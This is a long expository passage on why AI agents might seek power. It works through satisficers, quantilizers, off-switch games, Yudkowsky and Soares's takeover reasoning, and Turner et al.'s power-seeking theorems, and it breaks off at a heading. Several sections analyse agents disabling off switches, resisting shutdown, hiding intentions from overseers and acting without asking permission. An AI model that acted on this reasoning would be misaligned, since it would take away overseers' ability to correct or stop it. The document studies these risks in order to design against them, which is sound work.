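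BruceyB calls the example contrived, and it works only because Sally's threshold is the most anyone could expect from the game. If 8.5 were enough for her, she would have no reason to rewrite herself. The word "want" in Armstrong's title therefore fits only satisficers with demanding thresholds. The others don't mind becoming maximisers, which is still a problem if that is the first acceptable plan they find. They might equally build a separate maximiser, which would keep going after they were satisfied.

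Requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold from then on doesn't solve the problem. One participant in the discussion pointed out that the agent could blind itself or turn itself off, so that it would never receive evidence that lowered its expected utility.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise way to settle for less than the best, which MIRI summarised in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which assigns a probability to every action the agent could take, for example the probability that a human in its place would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up some fraction *q* of the total probability, and picks one of these at random, weighted by their original probabilities.

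With *q* = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth. No action can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, because

$$P_{\text{quantilizer}}(a) \le \frac{P_{\text{base}}(a)}{q}.$$

The expected harm is therefore at most ten times what it would be if the agent just imitated a human, and for *q* = 0.01 it is at most a hundred times. Suppose a human worker would break into someone else's computers on one task in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do so on at most one task in 10,000, however useful breaking in would be. A maximiser would break in whenever that was the best plan. As *When to use quantilization* explains, Taylor also proved that no other method gets more expected utility under the same limit on how much more likely any action can become.

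Quantilizing deals with the satisficer's indifference. A quantilizer will rarely seize a factory because people rarely do, and it will rarely build a maximiser for the same reason. MIRI's summary makes this last point in reply to objections like Armstrong's, noting that maximising is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize.

The guarantee is weakest for hard tasks. If only one in a million of the things a human might try would work, *q* has to be about one in a million for the agent to succeed reliably, and the limit on harm becomes a million times the human level. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a takeover requires ten unusual steps in a row, and the agent chooses each one separately with *q* = 0.1. Each step can then be ten times as likely as it would be for a human, so the whole sequence can be ten billion times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that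 quantilizers do badly in repeated games and that a lot depends on the choice of base distribution.

### Deadlines

Suppose the robot has to deliver the coffee by nine o'clock, and coffee that arrives later is worthless. After nine, it can no longer repair a failure, so it has no reason to keep checking whether it succeeded. (It might doubt its clock, but acting on smaller and smaller doubts brings smaller and smaller gains, just as it does with paperclips.)

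A nine o'clock deadline does much less to reduce a robot's reason to seek power before nine than after. If disabling its off switch takes five seconds, the robot has as much reason to do so before nine as it would with no deadline.

The robot also doesn't care what happens after nine, so it has no reason to turn off anything it has built that is still running. It might even promise another agent, one with longer-term goals, control of some machinery tomorrow in exchange for help with the coffee this morning.

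### Charging for effort and side effects

Caps, thresholds and deadlines only remove reasons to seek power, whereas a penalty for effort gives the agent a reason to avoid it. If the agent loses a little utility for every unit of effort, it will choose the workbench over the factory when either would do, and it will stop recounting its paperclips when another count is no longer worth the effort.

A small penalty is enough to deter an agent from seeking power when its task is easy, but not when the task is hard. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success with its own computers and a 60% chance if it takes over other people's. Taking them over adds half of the goal's value in expectation, so only a penalty larger than that will deter it. If designers penalize all effort at that rate, the agent may also refuse to do honest hard work. They need to penalize the theft in particular, which means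 deciding which side effects to penalize.

One reader in Grace's group thought this was easy and proposed telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone, disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual. The reader argued that anyone who can specify the paperclips can specify the rest. The rest seems harder to specify, though. It is fairly clear what counts as ten paperclips, but everything the agent does changes the world a little, and somebody has to decide which changes are part of going on as usual. Another reader suggested limiting the total energy used by the AI and everything under its control, which would be easier to measure. The limit has to cover everything the AI controls because otherwise the AI could get other machines to do the work.

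### One agent, many errands

People usually give an agent thousands of errands, such as fetching coffee, rather than building it for just one. Each errand has an end, but whether together they give the agent a long-term goal depends on what it cares about while working on one of them.

An AI agent that fetches coffee may care only about its current errand. When it finishes, it drops that goal and takes up another, so even over a thousand errands it never has a reason to prepare for the next one. Giving it a memory doesn't change this. Its designers may make it keep notes about which cafés are open, but it won't delay the coffee to write better notes.

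By contrast, suppose an agent wants to complete as many errands as possible, has time for 1,000, and succeeds at 95% of them. If more computing power would raise its success rate to 99%, it should be willing to skip up to 40 errands to get that power, since 99% of 960 is slightly more than the 950 it would otherwise complete. Like the robot that wanted to deliver as many cups as possible, it also has a lot to lose if someone shuts it down early.

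An agent has a long-term goal if it would accept a worse result on its current task to be in a better position for later ones, even if each task is short. People can give an agent such a goal on purpose. For example, keeping an inbox empty for a year is a series of two-minute jobs, but an agent whose goal covers the whole year has reason to protect its access to the account.

Ngo and colleagues think such goals could also arise without anyone intending them. They note that InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French, and suggest that more advanced systems might extend the same goal to much longer tasks. This is partly because "follow instructions" may be simpler for a neural network to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". The French result is weak evidence for this, since an instruction in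 French takes no longer to carry out than one in English. They also cite models that solved longer versions of algorithmic problems than those they were trained on. This evidence is more relevant, but a model can work on a longer task without having any goal that extends to the next one.

Even a permanent goal of following instructions needn't make an agent resist shutdown, because "switch yourself off" is an instruction too. An agent that aims to obey each instruction as it arrives will switch itself off when told to, but one that aims to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime has a reason to stop anyone from giving that instruction.

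## Why uncertainty and opposition favour keeping options open

An agent can know exactly what it wants and still be unsure whether its plan will work. For an agent with one fixed goal, this uncertainty is the strongest reason to want power, specifically goal-robust power, which gives it other ways to reach the goal.

Someone who wants a sandwich and has the ingredients at home has little use for this kind of power. Levinstein and Rushing explain that in chess, its usefulness depends on the stage of the game. In the opening, a player can't foresee how she will force checkmate, so she tries to control the centre and give her pieces room to move, which will help her whatever her opponent does later. Near the end, with few pieces left, she can often work out the small number of ways the game could go, and she aims directly at checkmate.

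A chess player wants to win throughout the game, but how much of it she can foresee changes. If she could calculate every line to the end, she would never need to think about good positions. Greater intelligence therefore reduces an agent's need for spare options wherever it makes events easier to predict. It helps less against an opponent who calculates just as well.

### What taxi money is worth

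In Levinstein and Rushing's airport example, suppose the bus fails 10% of the time, and money for a taxi would save 80% of those trips. Having the money then raises the traveller's chance of catching her flight from 90% to 98%, so it is worth 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 of the value of reaching the goal.

Now suppose she has to stop at a cash machine to get the money, and the stop might make her miss the flight. The last column of the table gives the largest risk she should accept.

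| Chance that the bus fails | Success without money | Success with money | Value of the money | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.8% | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 90% | 98% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 50%, because an opponent stops it | 50% | 90% | 0.4 | 44% |

However much money she has, it can raise her chance of success by no more than the chance that the bus fails. If the bus fails 1% of the time, even a private helicopter adds at most 0.01. A second backup adds less than the first. If the bus fails 10% of the time, another fallback as good as the taxi would add only 0.016, because she would need it only if both the bus and the taxi failed.

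The calculation assumes that the taxi usually works when the bus doesn't. Levinstein and Rushing point out that both depend on traffic, while the train depends on the state of the track. If traffic jams cause half the bus's failures and taxis get stuck in them too, the money is worth 0.04 instead of 0.08. They also describe a backup that takes no extra resources. A traveller who tries the train first can still switch to a taxi, but if she starts with the taxi, she loses the chance to take the train.

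Vanessa Kosoy suggested a more general version of the argument in a comment under TurnTrout's post about trade school. She pictured the world as a random network in which each point is a situation and each arrow is an action that leads to another situation. A point is powerful if the agent can get from it to most of the others. She argued that an agent at such a point will usually have several routes to each destination, so it can still get there if a few arrows turn out to be missing. Gaining power would therefore be more robust than taking a direct path if the agent has mistaken beliefs about the world.

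For example, suppose an agent thinks it can reach its goal in two steps, but each step has a 10% chance of being impossible. The direct path works 81% of the time. The agent could instead take one step to a hub that has three separate two-step routes to the goal, and see from there which routes are open. This works 89% of the time. The longer trip is worthwhile if the discount factor γ is above about 0.91 per step. If each step had only a 1% chance of being impossible, γ would have to be above about 0.99.

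Kosoy didn't prove her claim, and she left open which random networks would count as reasonable models of the world. The claim fails in a network shaped like a family tree, where the agent has exactly one route from the root to each other point. The trade school example has the same problem, since going there first doesn't add a second route into the careers that require college.

### Finding out before deciding

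Spare options help an agent only if it finds out in time which one it needs. If a traveller has money for a taxi but learns only five minutes before her flight leaves that the bus isn't coming, the money won't help her catch the flight. Learning about the bus earlier wouldn't help either if she had no other way to travel.

The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 about the value of finding out. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar arguments back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Good proved that an agent should always accept free information before it makes a decision, or at least that it can't expect to lose by doing so. If *f* stands for an available action and *E* for something the agent might learn, then

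$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_f \mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \;\ge\; \max_f \mathbb{E}[f].$$

The left side is the expected utility of learning first and then choosing the best action for each finding. The right side is the expected utility of choosing one action now. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare learning first to a government being able to choose a different tax system for each state. The government can't do worse overall than it would with one system for the whole country, because it could choose the same system everywhere. Tarsney uses similar reasoning to count information as a form of power, since an agent that has learned something can still do whatever it would have done without learning it.

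Information is "free" only if getting it uses up nothing, not even time, so the theorem doesn't imply that Sia should research grocery stores while someone waits for milk. The theorem also assumes that the observation doesn't affect how well the available actions turn out, that the agent maximises expected utility, and that it is certain it will update its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for adjusting probabilities to new evidence. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) doubts that real AI systems will meet the last condition, because conditionalizing exactly can take an impractical amount of computation and a sensible agent would allow for errors in its own updating. An agent that even slightly doubts its own updating can sometimes be right to refuse free information.

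Ahmed and Salow also give a case in which looking at the evidence leaves someone worse off. A clock has an unmarked face and a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position either way. She can bet that the number is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If she doesn't look, she thinks each bet has a 50% chance of winning and buys neither. If she looks when the hand is at 53, she can narrow it down only to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she buys the even bet and loses. She would lose in the same way wherever the hand pointed. The case relies on the disputed assumption that she can't tell exactly what evidence she has received, because otherwise she could work out that the hand must be at the middle number.

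### Choices that can't be undone

Economists have studied a similar reason to wait. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses environmental decisions under uncertainty, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the basic model. Someone must decide whether to preserve a piece of land or develop it, now or in a second period. Development is permanent, and its future benefits are uncertain, but she will know them by the second period.

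Suppose development will be worth either 100 or −60 in the second period, with equal probability, and preserving the land is worth 0. Building now also brings in 10 in the first period. It is therefore worth 10 + 20 = 30 on average. If she waits, she can build only if the news is good, which is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. If *B* is the second-period benefit of building, the advantage of being able to wait and learn is

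$$\mathbb{E}[\max(B,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[B],0) = 50 - 20 = 30.$$

This is the option value. She should build now only if doing so earns more than 30 in the first period. An analyst who replaced the uncertain benefit with its average of 20 would miss the option value and tell her to build immediately.

The result doesn't depend on dislike of risk, but she must learn something by waiting. Fisher points out that the option to postpone and the information are each worthless without the other. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, say that the original results covered all-or-nothing investments and benefits that rise linearly. They argue that the effect holds widely outside those cases too, with two exceptions they consider fairly special, whereas earlier economists had concluded that it often fails there.

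Option value can also count against seizing power. Openly attacking one's overseers is hard to undo, so an agent that expects to learn more later about whether it would succeed has a reason to wait. But being shut down may also be permanent, and the agent doesn't control when that happens.

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose a set of options now and pick one item from it later. For example, a diner might prefer a restaurant that serves both fish and steak to one that serves only one of them. Kreps proves that, under certain conditions, someone with such a preference behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. An agent with one fixed goal has no such uncertainty, but it may still want both an umbrella and sunglasses because it doesn't know what the weather will be. Kreps also assumes that a larger set is never worse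 than a smaller one contained in it. This assumption can fail when others are watching, because they may react to the options an agent has even if it never uses them.

### Opponents and off switches

An opponent may react to what the traveller does, whereas the chance of a bus breaking down doesn't depend on whether she has money in her wallet. In the table, the taxi money is worth 0.4 when an opponent stops the bus half the time, assuming he leaves taxis alone. If he can stop half of the taxis too, the money is worth only 0.2.

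Preparing may also alert him. Suppose he would stop the bus 10% of the time if he suspected nothing, but half the time if he saw her withdrawing cash. She has a 90% chance of catching her flight with or without the money, so withdrawing it gains her nothing. If he is already stopping half the buses, she would gain more by getting rid of him than by carrying money, since the bus would then always run. Opposition can therefore give an agent a reason to act against other people, which an unreliable bus does not.

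An AI agent's most obvious opponent is whoever controls its off switch. The coffee robot had little reason to disable its switch, because people were unlikely to use it during one short trip. But suppose a hospital robot's only goal is to bring a patient coffee that the doctor has forbidden, and there is a 60% chance that a nurse will switch the robot off on the way. If nothing else can go wrong, this robot gains from tampering with the switch even if the attempt has a 50% chance of getting it shut off. An agent therefore gains most from disabling its off switch in the cases where people have the strongest reasons to shut it down.

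Designers want an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise does its job well. *The shutdown problem* proves three theorems about how hard it is to design such an agent. They suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to influence whether someone presses the button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

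### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), co-written by Russell, proposes a way to remove a robot's incentive to disable its off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action worth *U* to her, where *U* may be positive or negative. It can act without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

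If the human allows the action only when it is good for her, waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. The robot's other choices are worth at most $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$. The landowner faced the same comparison, so waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Being switched off no longer counts as a failure for this robot, because it means the action would have been bad for the human.

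Neth illustrates this with an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob is more confident that the booking is good and puts the range at −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Rob should still ask, but gains only 0.5 by doing so.

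That small advantage disappears if Alice sometimes gives the wrong answer, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she isn't honest with herself. Neth calculates that the confident Rob should book without asking if the chance of a wrong answer is above about 1.2%, while the less confident Rob should keep asking until it reaches about 31%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that a robot shouldn't always defer, giving the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

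Good's theorem still applies when Alice makes mistakes, because Rob loses nothing by hearing her answer. But deferring also means obeying her answer. If Alice is wrong 2% of the time, the confident Rob would book the hotel whatever she said, so consulting her would not give her control. Neth thinks this undermines the purpose of the game, which was to make AI systems defer without anyone having to specify human preferences correctly. Designers would have to give Rob reasonable starting beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard. The objection matters most for irreversible actions. Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, and imagines an AI so confident in the plan that it carries it out without asking.

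Even a perfectly rational human may lack information. Suppose Rob knows that the hotel is much better than its website suggests. Alice may turn down a booking she would have enjoyed, so Rob can sometimes serve her better by not asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an AI helping such a human should sometimes avoid shutdown. Letting the AI and the human exchange a limited amount of information never makes the best achievable outcome worse, but it can make the AI defer less.

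The off-switch game gives an agent that only wants to deliver coffee no reason to let a human switch it off. Such an agent may be very unsure whether the café is open, but the human's decision gives it no information about whether the coffee is worth delivering. To give the agent a reason to defer, designers have to change what it ultimately wants and leave it unsure enough about what that involves. Uncertainty about how to reach a fixed goal, by contrast, gives an agent more reason to seek power. The reason to defer also weakens as an agent learns what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) warns that a robot will be less inclined to defer if it is too certain about a human's preferences and knows that the human is irrational.

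### Fast and reliable plans

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would prefer plans that are likely to work, whatever its goals. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they conclude that, other things being equal, the superintelligence would prefer a plan that takes a week to one that takes 100 years, because less can go wrong in a week. They also conclude that it would prefer plans in which other agents make few or no important decisions.

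A plan with a 1% chance of going wrong each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century but is almost certain to last a week. A plan that needs five people to cooperate, each with a 90% chance of doing so, has a 59% chance of working. The agent would do better to work alone if that gave it a 70% chance of success.

But a more reliable plan isn't always better. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible may prefer a 1% chance of making a million to the certainty of making a thousand. Levinstein and Rushing acknowledge that an agent might adopt a fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success. Reliability matters most for tasks that either succeed or fail, because the agent can't make up for a low chance of success with a better outcome.

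The risk of being stopped can give an agent a reason to start its task at once or a reason to gather power first. If the agent has a 1% chance of being stopped in each hour, a result *k* hours away is worth 0.99<sup>*k*</sup> of its full value to it, however patient it is. The risk acts like a discount factor, which favours starting at once. But gathering power may reduce the risk. If ten hours of preparation would make the agent safe from interruption, it has about a 90% chance of getting through those hours, after which it is certain to succeed.

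An agent with a one-hour errand should skip the preparation, since it already has a 99% chance of success. One with a 500-hour project should prepare, because it would otherwise have less than a 1% chance of finishing. The break-even point is a ten-hour task, the same length as the preparation. If preparing only halved the hourly risk, it would help with tasks longer than about 20 hours.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to want to stop people from building rivals. They describe this as an urgent goal with a deadline the AI doesn't control, and think it might push a young AI into acting prematurely. Such a deadline leaves the AI less time to gather power but also makes waiting more dangerous.

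A preference for plans that depend little on other people would discourage many takeover attempts. Unless an AI is far stronger than the people overseeing it, a successful takeover depends on many of them failing to notice or respond. Fetching milk, by contrast, depends on little more than a shopkeeper. Yudkowsky and Soares have a much more capable system in mind, and they expect it to hide what it is doing until people can no longer interfere.

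## The theorems showing that most reward functions favour more options

How much an agent gains from spare options depends on its goal, but a forecaster often has to predict what an agent will do without knowing its goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves theorems about which actions would be best for most of the goals an agent could have. The lead author, Alexander Turner, also wrote the post about trade school, and his co-author Rohin Shah had helped find the flaw in Turner's earlier interpretation.

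### Six ways to reward Pac-Man

The sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), illustrates the main idea with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can eat either a cherry or an apple. Suppose one of these three outcomes is worth 10 to him, another 5 and the other 0. There are six ways to assign these values.

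| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Pac-Man should go right in four of the six cases, so two thirds of these goals favour staying alive. This is because he can reach two of the three outcomes only by surviving. The result doesn't depend on him fearing death or on the particular numbers, as long as all three are different.

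The first row is a specific reward function that favours death:

$$R(\text{death}) = 10,\quad R(\text{cherry}) = 5,\quad R(\text{apple}) = 0.$$

If this is Pac-Man's goal, he should walk straight into the ghost. The four rows where going right is best describe other goals, so they give him no reason to go right. Counting rows helps only someone who doesn't know his goal, and it gives a two-thirds probability that going right is best only if all six rows are equally likely.

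### Power as an average over goals

To extend this to larger environments, Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. They use Markov decision processes, in which a goal is a reward function *R* that gives each state a number. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the total discounted reward that the best possible policy would collect from state *s*. The state's power is then

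$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions.

The formula subtracts *R(s)* because the agent gets that reward just for being where it already is. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1. For example, if every state gives a reward of 1, the best total is 1/(1−γ). Subtracting the first reward leaves γ/(1−γ), and multiplying by the factor gives a power of 1.

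Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In a state it can never leave, the agent's power is 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one forever, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With *n* states to choose from, its power is *n*/(*n* + 1). The first few options therefore add the most power, with the second adding 1/6 and the eleventh less than 1/100.

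This exact measure of goal-agnostic power assumes that the agent can always find the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore also define a version based on the policies that an agent knows about. By this measure, an agent can gain power just by learning. In an environment with five end states and the same random rewards, a very patient agent that moves at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 if it learns how to reach three of the end states, and to 5/6 if it learns how to reach all five.

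### What "most" means

A state's power depends on which goals go into the average. If the agent's only possible goal were to be shut down, no state would have more power than the shutdown state. To avoid this dependence, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states, as in the Pac-Man table. They then count how many of these versions favour each of two options.

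Let *f* and *g* be the quantities to compare, such as the power of two states. Then $f \ge_{\text{most}} g$ means that for every starting reward function,

$$\#\{R' : f(R') > g(R')\} \;\ge\; \#\{R' : f(R') < g(R')\},$$

where *R′* runs over all the relabelled versions. The same definition works for a probability distribution over reward functions, since its rewards can be relabelled in the same way.

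"Most" overstates this result. The inequality holds even if a reward function's relabelled versions split evenly between *f* and *g*, or if nearly all of them favour neither. It rules out only a reward function whose relabelled versions favour *g* more often than *f*.

The theorems also require comparing what an agent can do from different states. Each policy leads to a future, which is the amount of time the agent will spend in each state, with later visits discounted. One set of futures contains a copy of another if swapping the labels on some pairs of states turns every future in the second set into a future in the first. Roughly, an agent with the first set of futures can do everything an agent with the second can, but in different states.

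Two of Turner and colleagues' results use this comparison.

1. If the futures available from state *s* contain a copy of those available from state *s′*, then *s* has at least as much power for most rewards: $\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) \ge_{\text{most}} \text{POWER}(s',\gamma)$.
2. If the futures that follow action *a* contain a copy of those that follow action *a′*, then *a* is optimal at least as often for most rewards: $P(a \text{ is optimal}) \ge_{\text{most}} P(a' \text{ is optimal})$. This requires that the agent can reach the states beyond *a* and *a′* only by taking one of those actions now.

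Both results hold at every discount factor, and their proofs rely on swapping rewards. Suppose a reward function makes *a′* better than *a*. Swapping the rewards of the matching states lets the agent earn by taking *a* whatever it could previously earn by taking *a′*, so *a* becomes the better action. The swap therefore turns every reward function that favours *a′* into one that favours *a*, and it never turns two of them into the same one.

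The second theorem applies to choices where taking one branch closes off the other. This excludes cases like the trade school, where the agent can reach the college careers by either route. In an appendix to the paper, Turner and colleagues use an example with the same numbers to show that most goals don't automatically favour gaining power. One action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but two thirds of goals favour the second action.

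### Two rooms and a shutdown state

In the paper's main example, an agent starts by entering a room on the left, entering a room on the right or shutting down for good. Once inside a room, it can never leave. Each room has an entrance, an upper spot and a lower spot. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either spot indefinitely or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay only in the lower spot, and if it visits the upper one, it has to go back down on the next step.

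The agent can do everything in the right-hand room that it can do in the left-hand one, and it can also stay in the upper spot. Both theorems therefore favour going right over going left, however patient the agent is. The table shows the results for a very patient agent (γ close to 1) if each state's reward is again an independent random number between 0 and 1.

| First move | Power of the state it leads to | Share of goals for which it is best |
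|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.67 | 47% |
| Left | 0.58 | 29% |
| Shut down | 0.50 | 24% |

Even with goals this arbitrary, almost a quarter of the agents would shut themselves down. If γ were 0, an agent would care only about the next state, and each move would be best for a third of goals.

Left and right can also be favoured equally often. Suppose one of the eight states gives a reward of 1 and the others give none. Three of the possible positions for the reward favour going right, three favour going left and one favours shutting down. In the eighth case, the reward is at the starting point and makes no difference. The theorem still holds, because it requires only that right be favoured at least as often as left.

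Thorstad gives a reward function for this environment that favours shutdown. The reward is 3 for shutdown, 2 for each of the two spots in the left-hand room, 1 for each of the two in the right-hand room, and 0 everywhere else. With the rewards for shutdown and the upper right-hand spot swapped, the agent should go right if γ is above 1/3. A less patient agent should still shut down, because it would get 1 immediately and at every step after that, whereas the reward at the entrance to the right-hand room is 0.

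### Why the shutdown result needs a patient agent

Neither theorem covers the comparison with shutdown here, which is the one that worries people most. An agent that shuts down starts receiving reward for it at once, but an agent that chooses a room has to go through the entrance first, so their futures don't match.

Turner and colleagues deal with this by considering γ = 1, where the agent cares only about its long-run average reward and not about what it passes through on the way. They prove that a state then tends to have more power if the agent can settle into more long-run patterns from there, such as staying in one state or alternating between two. Their main theorem is that most reward functions favour ending up in a larger set of these patterns over a smaller one. So for any particular state, including shutdown, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else.

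They use the same result to argue that most rewards would make it best for Pac-Man to avoid dying straight away, because staying alive lets him reach thousands of other long-run patterns. This doesn't mean that agents avoid every state in which they could stop, since a robot that doesn't want to stay in the centre of a room may still cross it. But an agent can't pass through shutdown, so if it wants to end up anywhere else it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

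Power changes smoothly as γ changes, so if one action leads to strictly more power than another when γ = 1, it still does when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave open whether the results about which actions are optimal also hold when γ is close enough to 1.

A smaller example shows what can go wrong for an impatient agent. Suppose it can shut down or go through an entrance to a room where it can stay in either of two spots. The rewards for these four states are 10, 9, 6 and 0, in any order, which gives 24 assignments. The agent should go in if

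$$(1-\gamma)\,R(\text{entrance}) + \gamma\,\max\big(R(\text{upper}),R(\text{lower})\big) > R(\text{shutdown}).$$

Going in is better for 16 of the 24 assignments when γ = 0.99, but for only 10 when γ = 0.5, with shutting down better for the other 14. The room offers more choice, but a low reward at the entrance can outweigh that if the agent discounts future rewards heavily. In summarising the two-room environment, Thorstad ranks right above left and left above shutdown at every discount factor. This is a stronger claim than the paper makes, and it isn't true for all rewards when the agent is impatient.

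The result about shutdown applies to agents that care about the distant future nearly as much as the present. It therefore doesn't settle what to expect from an agent like Sia, who wants to deliver the milk as soon as possible.

### When someone has chosen the goal

Even for a patient agent, the theorems don't always determine whether a known goal favours keeping options open. Suppose a robot has just delivered coffee and can now switch itself off, wait in the kitchen, or wait in the hall. Its reward function assigns 1 to every state in which the coffee has arrived, so all three choices are equally good. Swapping the rewards of these states leaves the reward function unchanged, and the robot has no reason to prefer staying on. If its designers add a tiny reward for being off, it will switch itself off.

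A different goal could reward the robot for being in the hall, though nobody gave it that goal. More of the goals that distinguish between the three states favour staying on, but relabelling weights a sensible task and a scrambled version of it equally, although people are much more likely to give an agent the sensible one.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some relabelled versions may be more likely than others in practice. They also warn that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That seems plausible for long, open-ended tasks, but the theorems don't show how hard it is.

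The kind of power the theorems describe isn't always dangerous either. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is in a room with a vase. Most reward functions favour not breaking the vase straight away, because breaking it would leave the agent with fewer options. Most people would also want the agent not to break it.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, as an extrapolation, that patient agents tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. They say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power in their sense takes power from others. They also point out that the agent can't observe the whole situation in many real tasks, that trained systems rarely behave optimally, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power.

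### Agents that don't maximise anything

The sequel drops the assumption that agents behave optimally. Turner and Tadepalli replace it with a property they call retargetability. An agent's decisions depend on some adjustable setting θ, which could be a utility function or the reward function that its developers use in training. Let *p(X | θ)* be the probability that the agent brings about one of the outcomes in set *X*. The agent is retargetable from *A* to *B* if there is a relabelling φ such that

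$$p(A\mid\theta) > p(B\mid\theta) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(B\mid\phi\theta) > p(A\mid\phi\theta)$$

for every setting θ. In other words, whenever the agent leans towards *A*, one fixed change to its settings makes it lean towards *B*. If it is retargetable in this way, at least as many relabelled settings favour *B* as favour *A*.

The main theorem gives a stronger result when there are several such changes. If *n* relabellings turn each setting that favours *A* into *n* settings that favour *B*, with no overlap, then at least *n* times as many settings favour *B* as favour *A*. For Pac-Man, *A* is death and *B* contains the cherry and the apple. A relabelling can swap death with either fruit, so *n* is 2. The 2021 paper left open whether more options would produce a stronger tendency, and the sequel proves that they do. If going right gives an agent 500 times as many options as going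 left, then going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

The next table shows, for different decision rules, how many of the six assignments of 10, 5 and 0 make Pac-Man more likely to survive than die.

| How Pac-Man chooses | Survival likelier | Equally likely | Death likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Takes the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
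| Picks at random from outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Picks at random from all three outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always chooses death | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Only the last rule isn't retargetable, because changing the settings can't change its choice. Each of the first four gives Pac-Man a two-thirds chance of survival, averaged over the six assignments, which is the same as if he ignored his goal and picked an outcome at random. An agent that looks for the worst outcome survives just as often as one that looks for the best. So the tendency comes from there being more outcomes where Pac-Man survives than where he dies, not from anything specific to rational planning.

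The third rule is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any outcome above a threshold. With a threshold of 3, it accepts the outcomes worth 10 and 5. It therefore has a 50% chance of dying if death is worth 10 or 5, and always survives if death is worth 0. Turner and Tadepalli write that two thirds of the assignments favour survival for this rule too, but by their own figures only two of the six do, and the other four are ties. The theorem still holds because no assignment favours death.

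With a threshold of 6, this satisficer makes the same choices as a maximiser, and with a threshold of 0 it chooses at random. Either way, it survives two thirds of the time on average, because two of the three outcomes require survival. But if nine of the ten ways to finish an errand are harmless, an agent that picks one at random will usually pick a harmless one.

Turner and Tadepalli's result also covers quantilizers, but only if every outcome starts with the same probability. It doesn't apply to a quantilizer that starts from what a human would do, because some outcomes then start out more likely than others.

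### What to count in Montezuma's Revenge

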